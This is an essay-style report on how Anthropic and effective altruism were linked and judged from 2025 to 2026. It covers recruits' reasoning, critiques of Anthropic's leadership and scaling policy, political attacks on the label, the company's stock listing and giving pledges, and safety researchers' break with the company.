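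Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, decided to join Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced on 3 November that he would help design Claude's character and the written principles behind it. He thought this might be his best way to help the arrival of advanced AI go well. A frontier lab can do useful things that outsiders cannot, such as studying alarming behaviour in the newest models and giving regulators credible evidence of danger, and he thought Anthropic unusually likely to do them. He judged the company good for the world on balance, though with less confidence than he would have liked. He did not think his decision depended on that judgement, because a person can do good work inside a harmful institution.

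Carlsmith heavily qualified his endorsement. He put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and said that Anthropic might play an important part in causing it. He thought that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would forbid all of them to try. He also worried more about misaligned AI than he believed most of Anthropic did, and would probably have pushed harder for regulation. One reader said the essay amounted to a full justification for turning the job down. Another replied that Carlsmith weighed the objections differently, which seems right, since he believed other companies would carry on regardless.

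He also negotiated what he could say publicly. He would need Anthropic's approval to publish anything about his work there, but could write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He would consider losing that freedom in practice a strong reason to leave.

Karnofsky had defended the same choice that July in an interview with Robert Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation. He argued that too many of Anthropic's competitors do not want to slow down at all, whereas critics often describe the AI race as a trap in which every company would like to slow down but dares not do so alone. He thought these competitors would celebrate if Anthropic dropped out, and would recruit more easily. Even if everyone who shared his fears left the industry, he expected progress to slow only slightly and the world to be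 worse off on net.

Karnofsky argued that staying in the race lets a lab reduce risk in ways that other organisations can't. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, an approach he compared to Open Philanthropy's campaigns for cage-free eggs, which won pledges from companies far faster than advocates could have won laws. It can also attract staff by behaving responsibly, which puts pressure on rivals to do the same, and it can tell the world how powerful models behave. Karnofsky did not think everyone concerned about AI should work at Anthropic, and he warned that its combination of competitiveness and safety "may not last".

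### Samin's case against trusting the leadership

In December 2025 Mikhail Samin, who campaigns on AI risk, urged Anthropic's staff to stop giving their leaders the benefit of the doubt. The Wired answers had played down the company's EA culture, but Samin wrote that many employees hold broadly EA values. He argued that the company therefore has to appear to share those values to keep its staff, and that its leaders tell different audiences what each wants to hear. If he is right, the same leaders could seem less attached to EA in public and more attached to its concerns at work.

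Samin's central example is that Dustin Moskovitz and the former FTX executive Nishad Singh both came away from talks with Dario Amodei believing that Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said that the model did push the frontier. Samin also compared versions of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. In the October 2023 version, Anthropic promised to plan for a possible pause in training, but it dropped the promise from later versions without announcing it. A week before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that process a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model.

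He also faulted Anthropic's lobbying. Of the nine amendments Anthropic requested to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest models, he counted five as fully met and three as partly met, yet Anthropic never formally supported the bill. The company had also asked some departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising it and from revealing the ban. It began publicly releasing people from these agreements in July 2024, after an outsider exposed the practice. Nanda confirmed that he had signed one.

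Samin wanted employees to write down in advance what evidence would make them leave, and to consider stopping work on more capable models unless the company strengthened its governance. He doubted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could restrain the leadership, because an unpublished agreement with investors may prevent the directors the trust appoints from dismissing the chief executive. A reader of Carlsmith's essay said that the trust controlled three of the five board seats in late 2024, but that a large enough majority of shareholders could perhaps rewrite its powers.

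Some of Samin's evidence is easy to check, such as the changes to the scaling policy, but several of his claims about private lobbying rest on unnamed sources. Carlsmith had already considered some of the same facts. He too thought the secret agreements were bad, and he said that a broken promise about the frontier would count against Anthropic. But the company had at times held back to its own disadvantage, so he thought it had probably been sincerely reluctant and later become less so, rather than broken a promise. He thought the revisions to the scaling policy showed that no one should rely much on voluntary rules.

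One person who replied to Samin argued that it was a mistake to speak of trusting a company, because a company consists of many people with different aims. The respondent still thought that most Anthropic staff trusted their leaders too much, and that those leaders had been dishonest or careless about the frontier. But the respondent also thought that few employees had time to learn enough to second-guess the leaders usefully, and that the leaders had probably been right on some questions, including whether to push the frontier.

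Samin and the two recruits, Karnofsky and Carlsmith, would all prefer a slower race, and Samin accepted that the other frontier companies behaved worse. They disagree about what Anthropic would do when safety required large sacrifices. Karnofsky's argument relies mostly on measures that require little sacrifice, and Carlsmith was wary of any plan that needed the company to give up its commercial success. Their reasons for working there can therefore hold even if much of Samin's evidence is right. But an employee who stays because they trust Anthropic to stop when it has to is relying on the kind of promise that Samin documents it revising.

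### Judging a company that may fund the movement

The prospect of money from Anthropic complicates all of these judgements. In April 2025 Ozzie Gooen, commenting on burner2's post, estimated that EA-aligned people might hold Anthropic shares worth $5 billion to $30 billion or more. He wanted the movement to focus more on how those people used their wealth and power than on how they talked about EA. Jason replied that the estimate revealed a conflict of interest, because a movement hoping for Anthropic's money has a reason to go easy on the company, be harder on OpenAI, and favour policies that suit Anthropic.

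The conflict can matter even if no one is corrupt. A researcher may hold back criticism because a funder owns Anthropic shares, even if the funder would not have minded. Jason noted that he would not treat EA as a credible judge of cryptocurrency or of Moskovitz's company Asana either, but AI safety, unlike those, is one of the movement's causes. Outsiders could reasonably discount what effective altruists say about AI policy, and OpenAI would have a strong incentive to remind them of the conflict. Samin reported that Anthropic's opposition to SB 1047 had made some EA-aligned organisations less willing to spend money supporting the bill. Outsiders cannot tell whether the conflict influenced those organisations or whether they just thought the bill had become less likely to pass.

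Jason also doubted that EA values protect people from the temptations of money and power, since several effective altruists besides Bankman-Fried had been involved in the FTX fraud. He compared those values to a flu vaccine, which is worth having but doesn't replace other precautions, and feared that the movement was treating them like the much more effective measles vaccine. Gloor thought FTX would have gone very differently under a more honest leader, and concluded that choosing leaders well is important.

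Playing down the ties makes this conflict of interest harder to manage, because listeners cannot allow for ties they don't know about. Karnofsky handled it better when he told Wiblin that he was married to Anthropic's president and was not a neutral party. He gave this as one reason for working there, because a non-profit's main asset is its independence and nobody would have believed he was independent. Carlsmith planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose their value.

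LessWrong commenters on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* discussed whether safety staff should hold shares at all. One thought that anyone addressing the public should be as visibly free of conflicts of interest as possible, because so many people already believe that AI companies warn of extinction to drum up business. Inside the company, though, an employee with shares might be more persuasive when arguing for a costly precaution, since they would lose money too. Jason's only suggestion for the movement as a whole was a firewall between funders with Anthropic holdings and the people who decide on grants, which he thought "might help some".

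## The label in 2026: political attacks, Anthropic's stock listing and divided staff

### A warmer answer from Daniela Amodei

In a magazine profile published in 2026, Daniela Amodei said of effective altruism that some people overlap with a political ideology without having a political affiliation, and "that's more how I would think about it". She acknowledged some shared ideas but denied membership, much as her brother had in 2023. Speaking to Wired earlier, she had disclaimed knowledge of effective altruism and called it outdated, but the profile does not quote her doing either.

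Effective altruists who discussed the profile online disagreed about what had changed. Some found the new answer warmer and took it to mean that Anthropic's leaders were "lowercase" effective altruists, who hold the principles without identifying with the community. Another commenter thought Anthropic was managing its reputation after FTX and that its underlying position hadn't changed. Someone else suspected that Anthropic could no longer repeat the Wired answers because people had laughed at them so much, but also thought the new answer was more accurate. Both could easily be true, since ridicule for an evasive answer can push a company to give a franker one.

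Her comparison to political affiliation covers ideas and self-description, but not personal or financial ties. She is married to Karnofsky, a founder of the movement, and the siblings were early donors to GiveWell. The profile's writer, not she, brought up both ties.

### Officials take up the label

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth invoked effective altruism when he declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 27 February 2026. His department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted unrestricted use of Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In the statement, which Peacock (2026) reproduces in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*, Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" to strong-arm the military. He also wrote of "Anthropic's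 defective altruism", in a passage reproduced in another forum post, *Department of War*.

Anthropic called the designation legally unsound, promised to challenge it in court and said that no punishment would change its position on surveillance and weapons. A company can hold that position without any view about charity, so the label had little bearing on the dispute, except that it made a refusal over contract terms sound ideological.

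The attacks widened in September, after Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and other industry leaders called for slower AI development. President Trump called the danger from AI a hoax. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and its under secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). David Sacks, a Trump adviser, placed EA-linked organisations in a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

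*The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) traces the feud to the "Americanism" post, but Hegseth had used the same insult more than six months earlier, in February, when he attacked a single company over a contract. In September, officials were using the movement's name for almost anyone who wanted AI slowed down or regulated.

In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70 percent of effective altruists leaned left. They were also mostly white, male and young, which made the movement easy to caricature as an out-of-touch elite. She describes the political attacks on it as an attempt to discredit public worry about AI before that worry led to legislation. The attacks do not seem to have worked. Hostility to AI appeared to grow during the campaign, and a Politico poll found that 63 percent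 of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

The movement had critics on the left as well as the right. Gyauch-Lewis, in the left-leaning New Republic, presented EA as a philosophy that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced to justify hoarding wealth.

### The White House memo and the dinner

On 24 September, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described a memo circulating in the White House, written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. The adviser portrayed effective altruism as a cultish fringe that had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", a jibe at the movement's concern for animals. The adviser also mentioned Bankman-Fried and raised abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without tying any of these three issues directly to Dario Amodei.

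The memo named Amodei as one of the people who had built the EA network. It also named his sister, whose husband had led Open Philanthropy, and called these ties "The Anthropic knot". The family ties are on the public record, but the claim about Amodei is exaggerated. He was an early donor, pledge signatory and adviser, while other people founded and ran the organisations.

For Anthropic's side, Curi and Caputo relied on its leaders' earlier interviews, including the Wired remarks of 2025. Quotations that many effective altruists had criticised as misleading now served as the company's defence. A few days later, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's man of the moment* that, according to Anthropic, Amodei does not identify as an effective altruist but is sympathetic to some of the movement's tenets. If Berkowitz's paraphrase is close, Amodei had become slightly less sympathetic since 2023, when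 he said he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it".

By Sunday 27 September, Axios was reporting that Trump had personally invited Amodei to a private dinner at the White House. Amodei's critics disparaged him to the president hours beforehand. Months earlier, officials had advised against a meeting because, as one of them told Curi and Caputo, "Dario's a little too weird". Berkowitz noted that nothing had changed between the memo and the invitation.

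It is hard to find any harm that the label alone did to Anthropic. The supply-chain designation followed a dispute over weapons and surveillance. White House officials also had other complaints, including that the company employed too many "Biden-era liberals". Annual revenue was on course to pass $100 billion, more than ten times the rate of a year before, and investors still bought Anthropic's shares in record quantities two months after the memo. The attacks may have done more harm to people trying to build cross-party support for AI rules, a worry that Forlini reports.

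Years of distancing also didn't keep Amodei out of the memo. Opponents can still connect him with effective altruism through his donations and his sister's marriage, which he can't undo by declining the label. Accepting it might have made the attacks worse, but the adviser had plenty of material either way.

### The movement explains itself

EA organisations chose to talk to the press. In AFP's November article, which eNCA carried, Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism said the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". He saw the scrutiny as a chance to open up and said "We're on an up right now", citing attendance at an October conference in New York. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thought it good that the movement had no spokesperson, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

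The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work helped inspire the movement, was more combative. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Singer (2026) wrote that donors following GiveWell's advice had sent $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives, and contrasted this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid. He said he was not an "AI doomer" but thought effective altruists had been right early on about AI systems disregarding human wishes.

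Singer also credited effective altruists with inspiring leaders of AI labs to call for a slower pace. This was awkward for Anthropic, because the movement's defenders and Trump's advisers were now both telling the public that EA had shaped lab leaders' beliefs. One reader who replied to Singer wrote of "the EAs running tech companies" as though nobody disputed that they were EAs.

### The prospectus and the listing

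In its prospectus, published in October, Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also listed the Pentagon dispute and Dario Amodei's reputation as risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in a close reading titled *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. None of his ten main takeaways concerned effective altruism, which suggests the subject was not prominent in the filing.

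Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's founders hold a special class of share that lets them largely run the company, and that together with the employees they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust takes over only when enough founders have left. All three trustees had links to EA in March 2025, but under these rules even trustees drawn entirely from the movement could not force decisions on the founders and staff. He thought the trust looked like a good governance body, though not one built around AI safety.

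Investors could read about Amodei's history with effective altruism in the New York Times, which published an account of his early life on 5 November, two weeks before the listing, and traced his involvement to 2008. Shultz, who drew on that account, thought the Amodeis were smart to distance themselves from the movement after Bankman-Fried but "full of it" when they did so. Other outlets oversimplified the company's position. A photo caption on eNCA's version of the AFP story said Amodei denied "any link" to the movement, which goes well beyond declining the label.

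Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company had sold 980 million of them at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. FTX's bankruptcy estate had sold the last of its stake in 2024, so it gained nothing from the listing.

### How much money, and for which causes

The listing put a market price on several promises to charity. The news site TechCrunch estimated their value at $156 billion, and Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reworked the sum as the stock moved. The estimate assumes a price of about $95 a share and has these parts:

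- Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, 5 percent of the company as of June. At $95 they are worth about $80 billion.
- Employees have pledged stock worth an estimated $23 billion.
- Anthropic matches those pledges with its own shares, three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff. That adds roughly $53 billion, an average of about 2.3 shares for each one pledged.

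By 23 November the price had fallen to $87.64, and the same shares were worth about $144 billion. At the listing price of $83 they would be worth about $136 billion.

TechCrunch left out the founders' promise to give away 80 percent of their holdings. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts each founder's stake at about 240 million shares, or 1.68 billion combined. Eighty percent of that is about 1.34 billion shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price of $83, the figure reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). A month earlier, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the last private price, and its estimate was almost a third lower. Adding the founders' pledge to the rest brings the total to nearly $250 billion at the listing price.

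Little of this had reached a charity by the end of November. The prospectus calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders may have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares. The Public Benefit Fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, and Anthropic had set no timetable for its payments. Many employees could not sell or give away most of their stock until the spring.

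None of these estimates, including the $156 billion and $250 billion figures, is broken down by cause, so they don't show how much money would go to effective altruism. Some of Anthropic's first gifts went to causes that an effective altruist comparing costs per life saved would be unlikely to choose first. It promised $50 million to non-profits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first recipients included a food bank, a winter shelter and the firefighters' toy programme. The company also committed $200 million to work on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million to fellowships at non-profits. The Treasury secretary said at least one co-founder planned to give to Trump Accounts, a children's savings programme. The closest match to the movement's concerns was $40 million for Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but Canelakes classes that as policy spending, not charity.

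The employees' money seems more likely to reach EA causes. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its share-donation programme, and Shultz cites reports that some intend to give to EA-oriented organisations. He also quotes the writer Jasmine Sun, who spoke to dozens of employees and found that when they discussed the listing, they talked most often about where to donate the stock. Cameron Meyer Shorb, whose charity funds research on wild animal welfare, told Pollard that he had been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees and expected "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. He added that effective altruists had learned not to depend too heavily on any one funder.

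Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July, partly because it expected much more money for such work. Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their own Anthropic stake into an undisclosed non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. These moves are signs of what donors expect, and they give more substance to the conflict of interest that effective altruists debated in 2025, but they don't establish how much money is involved.

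The pledges also gave critics a new reason to attach the label to Anthropic. In *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, Scharpf (2026) argued that promising billions does not excuse building a technology that its makers call an existential risk. She added that development economists had worked out how to measure a charity's results long before effective altruists did. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, has recalled that early in his friendship with Dario Amodei, when both were doctoral students, they shared a car to an event and spent the ride discussing which causes "could do the most good", a question familiar to effective altruists.

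### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. He wrote in a series of posts on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were gambling with people's lives in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. According to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), his posts had 169 million views within days. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that he left two months before his equity was due to vest.

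*Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (Egypt Independent, 2026) reported a flood of messages within Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. paddo noted that Dario Amodei also agreed with Coxon on most points but set out a plan under which Anthropic would keep building.

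A week after the resignation, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel portrayed it as an operation by effective altruists. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) reported that Coxon had been a 2021 fellow at Newspeak House, a London centre for political technology that had reportedly taken EA grants. According to a research group's reading of its filings, the foundation Good Ventures also gave Coxon a $20,159 scholarship in 2022, though Goertzel called the exact figure "online gossip". He concluded that Coxon had been a committed "doomer" before he joined the labs and had timed his exit with the help of an experienced media network.

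If the details are right, Coxon probably worried about AI before he worked on it, and the popular story of a programmer who suddenly became frightened is wrong. The details don't show that anyone coordinated his resignation. Goertzel himself thought Coxon's fears were heartfelt and his technical credentials real. Coxon's background also doesn't affect whether he described the labs accurately, and Anthropic's own head of alignment science agreed with his description.

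Goertzel's fairest complaint was that Coxon had not presented himself as someone from the movement, which resembles burner2's complaint about the Amodeis. Moskovitz, whose foundation paid for the scholarship, was also an early investor in Anthropic. In the same week, the label was used to discredit a man who had left Anthropic in protest, and Trump's officials were using it against people who had called for a slowdown, including Anthropic's chief executive.

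### Safety researchers break with Anthropic

On 19 November, the day of the listing, Coxon was among more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. They demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI systems on their own. In New York that day, Daniela Amodei praised Anthropic's "safety-first" culture and joked that some people called the company weird.

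For her account of the culture clash, Nolan spoke to three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who told her that Anthropic had at times struggled to preserve that culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. Five people are a small sample, and the widespread interest in giving away stock suggests that at least some of the early habits survived. But new recruits were probably much less likely to come from the small community that had supplied the first employees.

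Some of Anthropic's old allies had by then turned against it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who later co-founded a body that sets standards for AI companies, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice" of people working on AI safety. He said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained committed to showing that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially.

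The fullest exchange came in October between Dario Amodei and Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies for a living. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces it. Calvin listed actions he thought didn't fit a company worried about catastrophe, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Anthropic had dropped its commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had also sent Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law.

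Amodei answered with his own list of choices that required sacrifice, including support for a California safety law, strict safeguards against biological misuse, the clash with the Pentagon and the 5 percent share donation. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better, but defended the new scaling policy's flexibility as necessary. He mainly argued that a lab can raise the whole industry's standards much more effectively when it is a leader. Karnofsky had made a similar argument to effective altruists in 2025, but the prospectus gives critics more reason to doubt it. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that its core business plan is the recursive self-improvement that the protesters wanted banned.

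Adler and Calvin were disputing Anthropic's safety record, not whether it belonged to the EA movement, and many people who care about AI safety have never been effective altruists. Still, the two communities overlap heavily, and by late 2026 some people in them were as eager to distance themselves from Anthropic as its leaders had been to distance themselves from EA. Mowshowitz thought that people's verdicts on the company depended largely on how hard they believed it was to make advanced AI safe. If care and competence are enough, Anthropic looks like the best of the labs, and if they aren't, he thought the outlook was grim for everyone.
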